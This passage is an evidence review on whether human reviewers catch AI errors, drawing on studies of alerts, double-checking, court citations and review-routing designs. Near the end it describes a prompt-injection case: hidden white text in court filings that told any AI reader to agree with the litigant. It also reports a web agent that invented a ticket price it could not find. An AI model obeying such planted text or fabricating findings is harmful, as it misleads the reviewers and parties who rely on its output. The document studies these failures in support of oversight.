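Some reviewers respond to a program's warnings instead of searching for errors themselves. Prescribing software, for example, warns doctors about allergies, high doses and drugs that interact. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who have seen many irrelevant warnings stop giving each one proper attention.

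The override rate can't by itself show whether checking has gotten worse, because dismissing a useless warning is the right response. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate, with ranges of 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. In one hospital, prescribers overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and a single pair of drug types accounted for half of the alerts.

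But some overrides do harm. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode drug interaction alerts most often. Experts considered 32% of them inappropriate, even though the software had been set up to leave out most unimportant warnings. All five studies that looked at harm in Poly and colleagues' review linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

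A more accurate AI can put its reviewers in the same position. If a checking program flags 80% of an AI's errors and 2% of its correct outputs, and 500 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, it raises 400 real alarms and 190 false ones, so about two in three alarms are real. If the AI improves until only 50 outputs are wrong, the same program raises 40 real alarms and 199 false ones, so only one in six is real. The program is as good as before, but reviewers now have good reason to expect each alarm to be false.

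### When a lower catch rate outweighs fewer errors

If the volume stays the same and false corrections are left aside, a more accurate AI reduces escaped errors as long as

new error rate ÷ old error rate < old miss rate ÷ new miss rate

where the miss rate is the share of errors that reviewers fail to notice. In the 2005 search experiment, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, but targets became fifty times rarer. In 10,000 displays, people would miss 350 targets at the highest frequency, 160 at the middle one and 30 at the lowest. At the rates that Evans and colleagues measured, readers would miss 600 cancers in 10,000 scans if half of the women had cancer, and 30 if 1% did. Rarity made reviewers worse, yet the fall in the number of targets mattered far more.

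The opposite can happen when the AI improves only a little and reviewers become much less careful. If its error rate drops from 5% to 4% while the miss rate rises from 30% to 40%, escaped errors rise from 150 to 160 per 10,000 items. A small change in the true error rate should not have such a large effect by itself, since Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in people's standard grew with the difference in frequency. But reviewers act on the error rate they believe. The radiologists in Reed's studies halved their reading time because of a number they had been given, so announcing that a new version is much more accurate could let through more errors than the improvement prevents.

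Rising volume can more easily cancel the benefit. The table below uses the earlier example of the team with 30 reviewer-hours a day. The catch rates marked with an asterisk are assumptions about how far they might fall when errors are rare.

| Situation | Errors made | Catch rate | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 items, 5% wrong | 15 | 70% | 4.5 |
| 300 items, 2.5% wrong, reviewers less alert | 7.5 | 50%* | 3.8 |
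| 600 items, 2.5% wrong | 15 | 45% | 8.2 |
| 600 items, 1% wrong | 6 | 45% | 3.3 |
| 600 items, 1% wrong, reviewers less alert | 6 | 30%* | 4.2 |

If the AI's error rate halves and volume stays at 300 items a day, more errors escape than before only if the catch rate falls below 40%. If the organisation instead uses the better AI to double the volume with the same reviewers, it has to deal with 8.2 escaped errors a day instead of 4.5, even if reviewers don't get worse at spotting errors when errors are rarer. The chance of an uncorrected error in each item still falls slightly, from 1.5% to 1.4%, but a patient or customer wouldn't notice the difference.

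## Does a second checker make each stage less careful?

Adding another check will help less than expected, and may even do harm, if people work less carefully because they know somebody else is checking too. This diffusion of responsibility can affect both earlier and later stages. A doctor may write a prescription hastily because a pharmacist will look at it later, and the pharmacist may skim it because a doctor has already considered it. With AI, the people who build or buy a program may accept more errors because a reviewer will check its output, and the reviewer may relax because a capable program produced it.

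Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. It is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, and when partners duplicate each other's work, according to *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023). At least the last two conditions usually hold when a person reviews a good AI's output.

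### Circuit boards that a robot had already inspected

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested whether social loafing also occurs when the partner is a robot. They had 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. About half of the students worked alone. The others saw marks that a robot arm had apparently placed on the defects, and had to find any defects it had missed. The researchers had actually set the marks in advance. The marks covered all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session, but only 19 of the 24 in the last quarter.

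Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of the five unmarked defects (85%), while students working after the robot found 3.30 (66%). The students who worked after the robot therefore missed more than twice as many defects on average.

The students' visible effort didn't reveal this. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board students uncovered and how long they took. Both groups uncovered about 90% of the surface, sped up from roughly 19 seconds per picture to 11, and reported working hard and feeling responsible for the task. But the mouse recorded only what a student had in view, and recognising a fine crack also takes attention. *Lean back or lean in* suggests that students working after the robot kept up the routine of uncovering the boards but thought less about what they saw.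 It compares them to pilots who looked at the autopilot's mode display but didn't notice that the mode was wrong. A manager who logged only reviewing time would miss such a decline.

Diffusion of responsibility may not be the cause, since the two groups felt equally responsible. Students working with the robot may have trusted it because it had made no mistakes in 240 pictures. They had also found nothing new in those pictures, while students working alone kept finding defects, so the low-prevalence effect could have contributed. The evidence for the difference is also modest, because it rests on five defects and about 20 people per group, and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test.

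The robot still improved the overall result. If students left its correct marks in place, a student and the robot together found about 94 of the 96 defects, compared with about 77 for a student alone.

### Two people watching the same automation

Cymek's earlier *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) provides clearer evidence that shared responsibility reduces checking. Participants had to cross-check an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner who was checking the same system. Partners who expected the researchers to evaluate only the team's result made fewer checks and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

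A loss of 25% per person would not normally cancel the benefit of a partner. If one person alone finds a share p of failures, two partners who each find 0.75p, and whose misses are independent, together find

1 − (1 − 0.75p)²

This is more than p unless p is above about 89%. So either people working alone found nearly everything, the partners missed many of the same failures, or the experiment was too small to show a modest gain.

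A flight simulation also found no detectable benefit from a second person. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes the study, which compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, although the instruments were always right. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. A second crew member made no detectable difference to either number. However, the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the buttons. The second person may therefore have been too busy to help, rather than less careful.

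In another of Skitka's experiments, participants who felt they could off-load responsibility onto the aid made more errors. Similarly, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so the difference may be due to the kind of pilot who feels accountable.

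### Does the earlier stage relax too?

The more serious objection to relying on human review is that it makes earlier stages less careful. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested whether people put in less effort when someone else inspects the same images before or after them. Participants searched for a rare letter E in noisy images made to resemble mammograms. Some worked alone, some knew that a second inspector would follow, and some were the second inspector. In one experiment, second inspectors saw no marks from the first inspection. In the other, they saw marks that the researchers had set, which were correct in the first three blocks of images and missing in the last.

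| | Alone | First of two | Second of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden: targets found per block, out of 9 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Marks visible: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Marks visible: targets found in the last block, out of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

First inspectors did not slacken in either experiment. They found slightly more targets than people working alone, though the difference could be due to chance. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time per image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. Pairs found 71% of targets when the marks were hidden and 67% when they were visible. Individuals found about 40% in the first experiment and less than 40% in the comparable conditions of the second.

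Earlier studies that Cymek reviews had similar results. Inspectors looking for flaws in copper components did no worse when they expected a second inspection. In experiments on the quality of chemicals, first checkers kept up their effort, while second checkers did much less if they could see a reliable partner's verdicts. When people proofread documents, the second reader took less time and missed more errors when the first reader was very reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable.

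These results count against a general tendency to relax when somebody else will check later. But an inspector has the same task whether or not anyone checks afterwards, while a designer decides how many errors to accept before release and can save time or money by accepting more. The main criticism of relying on later review depends on designers or authors lowering their standards when they expect it, and there is little direct evidence that they do. Ontario gave accuracy little weight when it chose AI scribes, which is consistent with that criticism, but nobody has shown that it did so because it expected doctors to review the output. Cymek also cites interview studies in which hospital staff described double-checking as a risk to individual responsibility, but interviews record only what people believe happens.

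Srinivasan and colleagues found diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents (*Aligning AI Teams*, November 2026). The teams checked less than single agents and ignored problems more often. This is evidence about how AI agents work together, but we can infer little from it about the people who design them.

Even careful designers could sensibly lower their standards if they overestimate how many errors reviewers fix. If reviewers find and fix a share d of upstream errors, then removing 100 errors upstream prevents 100 × (1 − d) errors from escaping review. A designer who believes that d is 90% expects to prevent ten. If d is really 35%, the same improvement prevents 65, so the designer undervalues accuracy by a factor of 6.5.

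Managers may well hold such mistaken beliefs. Tilo (2026), in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, reports a survey of 514 American workers by TRADESAFE, a seller of workplace safety equipment. Among company leaders, 74% said someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents before use, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. Leaders were more likely than frontline workers to know how their company produced these documents, so some may know of reviews that others do not see. It is harder to explain why so few safety professionals reported such reviews, since they would be obvious reviewers.

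### How an added safeguard can backfire

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could reduce security. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) lists Sagan's three reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

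A common-mode error is a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once, as when a new guard secretly works for the attackers. With AI, this could happen if a reviewer checks an answer by asking the same model again. Social shirking occurs when each guard feels less responsible because there are other guards. Overcompensation means taking greater risks because of the added protection, as a company would do if it hired reviewers and then released a less accurate program.

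Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the reasoning is coherent, but the size of each effect depends on how real guards behave.

For overcompensation, it is easy to calculate how large the effect would have to be. If reviewers fix a share d of errors, adding them increases the number of escaped errors only if upstream errors grow by a factor of more than

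1 ÷ (1 − d)

With d at 90%, the upstream stage would have to make ten times as many errors to cancel out the benefit of the check. With d at 35%, a 54% increase would be enough, for example if the AI's error rate rose from 3% to 4.6%. A weak check is the easiest to cancel out, and a company that believes its weak check is strong has the most reason to relax. Sagan's argument shows only how an extra safeguard can do harm, and we would need measurements to know whether it usually does.

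### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain high-risk drugs before giving them to a patient. A classic study cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single checking. These figures count the errors that remained after checking, so the 29% reduction already accounts for any carelessness that the second check encouraged in the first nurse. But double-checking prevented only one error for about every 1,160 checks, and the researchers questioned whether so small an effect mattered clinically.

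Other studies favour double-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* links it to a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. In *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists*, a survey at eight Ethiopian teaching hospitals, anaesthetists who did not always double-check their drugs were more likely to report errors. The survey also cites an American randomised trial in which double-checked doses had a lower risk of error. The trial's finding came from a regression, so other differences between double-checked doses and the rest may explain part of it.

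The overall evidence is weaker than these results suggest. According to the study of antimicrobial doses, a systematic review found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single checking, partly because most studies did not establish whether nurses had checked independently. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* describes what appears to be the same review as showing that double-checking is ineffective, which is a much stronger claim.

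Staff often leave out most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff prepared an opioid, participants performed a median of one of the seven double-check steps, and fewer than half checked the dose. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the reasons. It also notes that in some "double-checks", one nurse just confirms what the other has said. Diffusion of responsibility could explain part of why double-checking has only a small benefit, but a second check that is barely carried out would also have little benefit.

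Comparisons between hospitals can't easily separate these causes. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, those that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. Units with no double-check did not differ clearly from those that checked every drug. If double-checking were the main cause of the difference, the units without it should have done worst. Perhaps some units introduced checks because they had many errors, or perhaps some were more willing to report errors.

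### Invented citations in a judge's order

In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, decided in May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia described how false citations got past both a prosecutor and a trial judge. Payne had asked for a new trial after a murder conviction. The prosecutor used AI to draft briefs opposing the request and a proposed order for the judge, and later acknowledged that nobody had independently verified the AI's citations. In September 2025 the judge denied the request in an order that contained at least nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for.

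According to Law & Crime, the prosecutor's proposed order had 37 pages and the judge's final order had 33. Somebody had therefore changed the text but left the false citations in, just as the physicians edited faulty replies to patients and still sent the errors. The same citations appeared in the prosecutor's briefs, so comparing the order with the briefs would have made them look more reliable, and a checker would have had to look up the cases to discover that the citations were false.

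The ruling doesn't explain why the judge missed them. The judge may have relied on the prosecutor, or may not usually have looked up citations in proposed orders. The ruling also doesn't show that the prosecutor took less care because a judge would read the draft. Both checks failed, but we can't tell from this case whether either one made the other less careful.

In an earlier, similar case, *Shahid v. Esaam* (Court of Appeals of Georgia, 2025), a trial judge's order in a divorce relied on two fictitious cases. The wife's side pointed this out on appeal. An opponent in court has a strong reason to look for mistakes, which a colleague asked to approve a document may lack. The appeal court cancelled the order and fined the husband's lawyer $2,500 for a frivolous request for legal fees that cited another fictitious case. It did not determine who had put the false cases into the order.

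Court cases like these come to light because somebody caught the error, so they can't show how often such errors escape notice. Such errors also seem to occur outside the courts. According to a figure cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), about one in twenty papers accepted after peer review at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented.

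### Who gets the blame

Naito explains that the researcher Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for an automated system's failure without having had meaningful control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. A reviewer could be in this position if an employer held them responsible for every error but gave them only a few seconds to check each item.

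The prosecutor in the Payne case does not fit this description, because she chose to use AI and could have looked up every citation. The Supreme Court suspended her from practising before it for six months, required 12 extra hours of training, and admonished her and her office. It cancelled the trial judge's order but did not penalise the judge, and only urged trial courts to review proposed orders carefully. The court therefore put most of the blame on the person who submitted the errors rather than on the later reviewer who let them through. Two justices objected to admonishing the district attorney, who they said must be able to rely on her staff. The majority replied that it had admonished the office, not the district attorney personally.

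TRADESAFE's survey also tested whom workers would blame. Each respondent read about a faulty safety procedure that a person had written, an AI had drafted without review, or an AI had drafted and someone had then reviewed. When an unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, 56% blamed company leaders or the safety department, and 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. The share blaming leaders or the safety department was 49% for the human-written procedure and 39% for the reviewed AI draft.

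Tilo does not report whom respondents blamed instead when a review had taken place, so the blame may or may not have shifted to the reviewer. The accident was hypothetical, and only 18% of respondents said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety documents. But if people judge real accidents the same way, adding a review protects an organisation's leaders from some of the blame even when the reviewer misses the error.

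## Which changes make later review catch more errors?

Adding a second reviewer often helps less than expected, so designers also try to improve review by one person. They may delay showing the AI's answer, show an explanation beside it, choose better reviewers or send them only some of the outputs. These changes can also affect how often reviewers make correct outputs wrong. When the AI is accurate, even a small rise in these false corrections can cancel the gain.

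### Judging the case first

If the AI's answer stays hidden until reviewers record their own, they have to examine the case unaided, and any disagreement becomes obvious. This is a form of cognitive forcing, in which an interface makes people think before they can accept advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that earlier research found cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but demands more effort.

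In the heart-sound experiment, participants who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's still gave up correct answers. People may be less likely to do this when they feel more confident. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 people solving visual puzzles had reached a different answer from the AI. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were 42% lower. Someone who switched half the time at a confidence of 2 would switch about a quarter of the time at 4.

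The analysis adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right, so the link isn't just due to confident people being right more often. A confident reviewer may therefore also keep a wrong answer that the AI would have corrected. The researchers added this analysis after the experiment, and it doesn't show that judging first makes people more confident.

Having reviewers judge each case before they see the AI's output takes as long as an unaided review, so it suits work that people would do in full anyway. The "safety net" in German breast screening worked this way, but it used the AI to catch cases the radiologists had missed, so it doesn't show that radiologists catch more of the AI's misses.

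### Explanations

Explanations that could expose an AI model's bad reasoning did not clearly help clinicians catch its errors in a 2023 experiment in the medical journal *JAMA*. In the experiment, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states read written cases with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patients' breathing failure. They were right 73% of the time without AI and about 62% with a deliberately biased model. When they also saw an image showing what had influenced the biased model, they were right about 64% of the time, an increase that could be due to chance.

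Some of these images should have revealed the models' bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed the AI focusing on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician had to notice this, recognise that the feature didn't matter to the diagnosis and then work out the right answer alone. With the unbiased model, clinicians gained 2.9 percentage points over their unaided accuracy without explanations and 4.4 with them.

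Explanations also added little for specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

Mishra and colleagues measured corrections and false corrections separately. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that was right for 75% of the cars by design. Half of the participants also saw written explanations. For 1,000 cars, the results would look like this:

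| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected, out of 250 | 100 | 94 |
| Correct recommendations rejected, out of 750 | 226 | 191 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 376 | 347 |

The explanations improved the overall result only because people followed the AI more often. People corrected no more of its errors with explanations than without them, and may have corrected slightly fewer. Both groups would have done better by accepting every recommendation, which would have left 250 wrong decisions.

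The researchers also showed some participants two separate assessments by the same model, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. When the two agreed, participants who could see this corrected 25% of wrong recommendations, compared with 37.5% for those who saw only the overall recommendation. Yet agreement was no reason to trust a recommendation more, since the AI was right for 75% of cars whether its assessments agreed or not. When the assessments disagreed, participants corrected about 46% of wrong recommendations whether or not they could see the disagreement.

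Mishra and colleagues suggest that explanations of this kind describe how the AI reached its answer without adding evidence about the car. A buyer can find the reasoning plausible and still have no way to tell whether the price is fair. Explanations can save time, as highlights did for Snapchat's moderators, but the highlights didn't make the moderators measurably more accurate either.

### Making an answer quicker to check

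A display can instead show the reviewer the evidence directly. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested this for debt cases in Los Angeles, where a creditor can win by default if the debtor doesn't respond. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant that states whether the filings meet each requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. The software discards any quotation it can't find in the original filings, so staff may see irrelevant quotations but not invented ones.

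In a randomized experiment, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant. In an average case, students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and took 26% less time. The published rates can also be used to estimate the two kinds of error, based on 204 case reviews in each group and the five requirements that some cases failed.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
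|---|---|---|
| Real defects found, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Requirements wrongly marked as not met, out of 931 | about 128 | about 70 |

So most of the gain came from avoiding false alarms. Six of the eight extra defects came from one requirement, that the creditor must not ask for more than the original complaint did. The time saving was largest where students would otherwise have searched many pages for a date, a balance or an address. Checking a quoted date against the page is much quicker than finding it in a file that averages 55 pages.

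These were defects in creditors' filings, not errors by the AI. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but on several requirements, students without the assistant judged more of those items correctly. The comparison group had no AI, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the quotations from that of the recommendations. Both groups also had up to ten minutes per case, far more than court staff get.

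*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies at Microsoft of a harder checking task, in which people reviewed the work of an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. Each study had 12 participants. In the first, ten of the twelve completed attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had made up a child's price because it couldn't find one, and only half of the participants in those attempts noticed.

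The last study compared the agent's usual record of steps and screenshots with a new display. This added a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, along with the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two of them wrong. The study's published averages imply these counts:

| | Usual record | New display |
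|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants rejected two fewer correct answers; they caught as many errors as before. The numbers are too small to rule out a real gain or loss in the catch rate, but there is no sign that it improved. Participants who missed an error also felt more confident.

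The court assistant may have done better because its quotations came from the filings, so they could contradict its conclusion. In the Microsoft study, the researchers filled in the list by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the list marked it as met with a green tick, which made the error more convincing. The web also has no fixed set of pages to check, and one participant said they could verify individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

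### Choosing reviewers by tested ability

Police and border officials often review the matches that face-recognition software suggests, but people differ widely in how well they recognise faces. In *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) compared people's judgements of how similar two faces were with the output of six recognition systems. Nearly 4,000 participants took a standard test of face recognition, and the systems' output was closest to the judgements of those who did well on it. Dobolyi told CU Boulder Today (*Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?*, 2026) that an average person may be no better than a given system, and that organisations should measure how good each reviewer is.

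That is sensible advice, but the study measured agreement with the software, not how often people caught its mistakes. High scorers might catch more of them because they are better at the task, but they might also miss them if they find the same pairs of faces confusing. As with radiologists and AI, the best reviewer is one who does well on the cases the program gets wrong, and that person may not have the highest overall score.

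Reviewers' ability is also not enough if they don't use it. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people often left a simulated facial recognition system's errors uncorrected, even on face pairs that people usually find easy. They also overturned correct decisions, so people and system together did worse than the system alone.

Testing reviewers is a better way to identify accurate ones than relying on their job experience. In an experiment with software that screens passport applications, passport officers who used it daily were no more accurate than students, while highly trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. Testing takes time only once, but giving all the work to the few who do best leaves each of them with more cases.

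### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

If a program can flag its doubtful outputs, reviewers can spend their time on those. This deliberately lowers reach, in the hope that the unreviewed outputs contain few errors.

*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off on the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A language model had to decide whether each change of drugs began a new line of therapy (a new stage of treatment). Clinicians had already decided this for every patient, so the researchers could simulate different ways of choosing which patients to review. They counted the model as wrong on a patient if it made at least one wrong decision.

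| How the system chose patients for review | Share reviewed before only 5% of patients still had an error |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| By the model's stated confidence | 62.2% |
| By how often clinicians had overturned similar calls | 44.6% |
| With perfect knowledge of which patients were wrong | 29.8% |

The method that reached 44.6% doesn't rely on how sure the model claims to be. It groups similar changes of treatment and estimates the chance that a call is wrong as

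(e + 4p) ÷ (n + 4)

where n is the number of similar calls that clinicians have reviewed, e is the number they overturned, and p is a starting estimate. Suppose the starting estimate is 20%. After clinicians have reviewed 16 similar calls and overturned one, the estimate falls to 9%. If they overturned eight, it rises to 44%. This works well when errors cluster. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of all treatment changes but only 5% of the model's errors, whereas changes involving a transplant made up 9% of changes and about a third of the errors.

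The 5% figure holds only if clinicians correct every error they see. The table implies that roughly 35% of patients had an error at the start, so about 30% of all patients would have an error and be reviewed. If reviewers missed half of these errors, about 20% of patients would still have one. Reviewers might do somewhat better than they would on a random sample, because about two thirds of the records they received would contain an error, so the low-prevalence effect (people miss more errors when errors are rare) should be weak.

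*Pinocchio* (2026) reports a similar result for a financial application, where reviewing the half of outputs with the lowest reliability scores would show a person 83% of the errors. Nobody would have reviewed the 571 outputs that the system labelled reliable, 27 of which were wrong. If reviewers caught half of the errors they saw, review would remove about 42% of all errors.

Routing fails when the AI is wrong but gives no sign of doubt. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, had three small open models answer questions about company accounts, then asked each question eight more times. Wang counted a model as confident if all its answers matched. On one set of questions, 15% to 23% of these confident answers were wrong. A model that repeatedly uses the right figures in the same wrong calculation will get the same wrong answer, so agreement between attempts doesn't show that the answer is correct.

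The most accurate of the three models got 30% of answers wrong, and it was confident in nearly two thirds of those. If a person reviewed every answer on which the model's attempts disagreed, they would review 17% of answers but see only 37% of the errors. Even if they corrected every error they saw, 19 in every hundred answers would still be wrong. Because reviewers would see only the less confident errors, they might also conclude that the AI usually shows low confidence when it is wrong.

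A program that reads the model's internal activity can find some of these errors. When reviewers could check 20% of answers, Wang's version sent them 45% of all errors, compared with 37% when the model judged its own answers and 20% with random selection. The program needs access to the model's internals, and it did worse on a type of question it hadn't been trained on. Larger models make fewer of these mistakes, but any they make confidently remain a problem.

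### An AI checker before the person

A checking program can flag possible errors within outputs instead of choosing which outputs a person sees. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested this by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and running them through nine configurations of general AI models and two commercial review tools. The best caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All of them together caught 93.

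Pooling helped because the systems missed different errors, whereas running the same model three times found nothing new. But the systems' misses were far from independent. If they had been independent, the chance that all eleven systems would miss a particular error would have been about one in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. Instead, all eleven missed seven errors, each of which was something Litvak had deleted from the paper. One was the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures, which a careful reviewer would have asked for.

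The best model cost about 30 cents per paper to run, although one commercial tool cost around $50. The reviewer's time is the larger burden. The best model made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 on each, and only seven per paper matched a planted error. At a minute per comment, reading one paper's comments would take most of an hour. All eleven systems together made about 3,600 comments, including duplicates, which would take six hours per paper to read at the same pace.

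Many of the other comments may have been right, since the original papers had faults of their own. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the test can't show how many false corrections a reviewer who trusted the checker would make. An AI model judged whether each comment matched a planted error, and a person only spot-checked its judgments.

Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in AI judges of clinical notes, even though these judges could read the full conversation. The researchers made pairs of notes that differed by one error and checked whether the judge gave the faulty note a lower score. Depending on their design, judges did so for 79% to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but for only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission, where guessing would get 50%. A clinic would have only single notes to judge, and on those, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often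 than notes without errors.

Fox and colleagues had an AI list the facts in the conversation, then look for each one in the note. This worked better than asking "is anything missing?", which gives the AI no particular passage to examine. One version detected 36.9% of notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 6.2% of sound notes. A slower version that checked facts one by one detected 24.6%, raised false alarms on 2.7%, and named the missing fact.

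In 1,000 notes, of which 150 had an omission, the faster version would raise about 55 real alarms and 53 false ones. The slower version would raise about 37 real alarms and 23 false ones. A doctor could deal with either number of alarms quickly, but 95 or more notes with omissions would pass without one. Neither version could reliably detect that a fact was missing from its proper place if the note mentioned it elsewhere. Doctors who took the absence of an alarm to mean that a note was complete might miss omissions they would otherwise have caught. The developers who reviewed code after GPT-4 had reviewed it seem to have missed faults in this way.

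Neither Litvak nor Fox and colleagues measured what people did with the checker's findings, so their results show how many errors a program can point out but not how many a person and a program would correct together.

### Which results have more than one test behind them?

Of these changes, adding explanations of the AI's output has the most consistent record, but that record is poor. Explanations did not clearly help hospital clinicians recover from a biased AI's errors, and they did not lead people judging car prices to correct more wrong recommendations. Explanations can still improve overall results by making people follow a good AI more often, but designers can't count on them to help reviewers catch more errors.

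In tests on cancer records and financial questions, ranking outputs by risk showed reviewers more errors than selecting outputs at random. Those tests assumed that reviewers would correct every error they saw. AI checkers have also found errors in more than one kind of document, and alerts in German breast screening led radiologists to cancers they had first judged harmless. The checkers were weakest at finding omissions in both psychology papers and clinical notes, so a reviewer's time may be best spent looking for what is missing.

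The evidence for the court assistant is still a single result with law students, and there was no sign that the Microsoft display raised the catch rate. The face-recognition study gives a reason to try choosing reviewers by ability, but it does not show that this catches more AI errors. Theory and some earlier research support having reviewers judge first, but doing so did not protect participants in the heart-sound experiment. Testing the same court assistant with and without its quotations would show whether the benefit came from checking against the source.

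## What should a designer show before counting human review as a safeguard?

A plan that relies on human review assumes that reviewers will correct a certain share of the AI's errors, and a designer can test that assumption. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, argues that the words "human review" in a risk assessment don't describe a safeguard. An organisation should be able to explain what the reviewer controls and show that reviewers catch realistic failures under their actual working conditions.

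It makes sense to gather the evidence in the order below, because a weak early step limits what the later ones can achieve.

| What to show | How to find out | What would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Which errors reach a reviewer | Audit a random sample of all outputs, including those nobody reviews | Serious errors among the unreviewed outputs |
| The catch rate for each serious kind of error, at normal workload | Seed errors and re-review approved items blind | A good average that hides a low rate for the most dangerous kind |
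| The rate of false corrections | Recheck a sample of the reviewers' changes | Reviewers spoil about as many outputs as they repair |
| Time to correction against time to harm | Compare the two for past errors | Harm often comes first |
| The reviewer's power to change the outcome | Follow noticed errors through to the final output | Noticed errors that take effect anyway |

Reviewers may not see everything that the AI reads. In an American court case that Hopkins describes, a litigant's court filings contained tiny white text on a white background that told any AI reading the filings to agree with him. The court wasn't using AI, so the trick had no effect, but a person checking an AI's summary of those filings would not have seen the instruction that distorted it.

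The test must also match reviewers' normal workload. The law students who tried out the court assistant, for example, had far more time per case than court staff do.

A correction can come too late to prevent harm. Uber automatically deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and the drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Reinstating a driver a week later would not by itself restore the income already lost. A designer should look at the slowest corrections as well as the typical one, since the median can be six hours even when a tenth of cases take three days.

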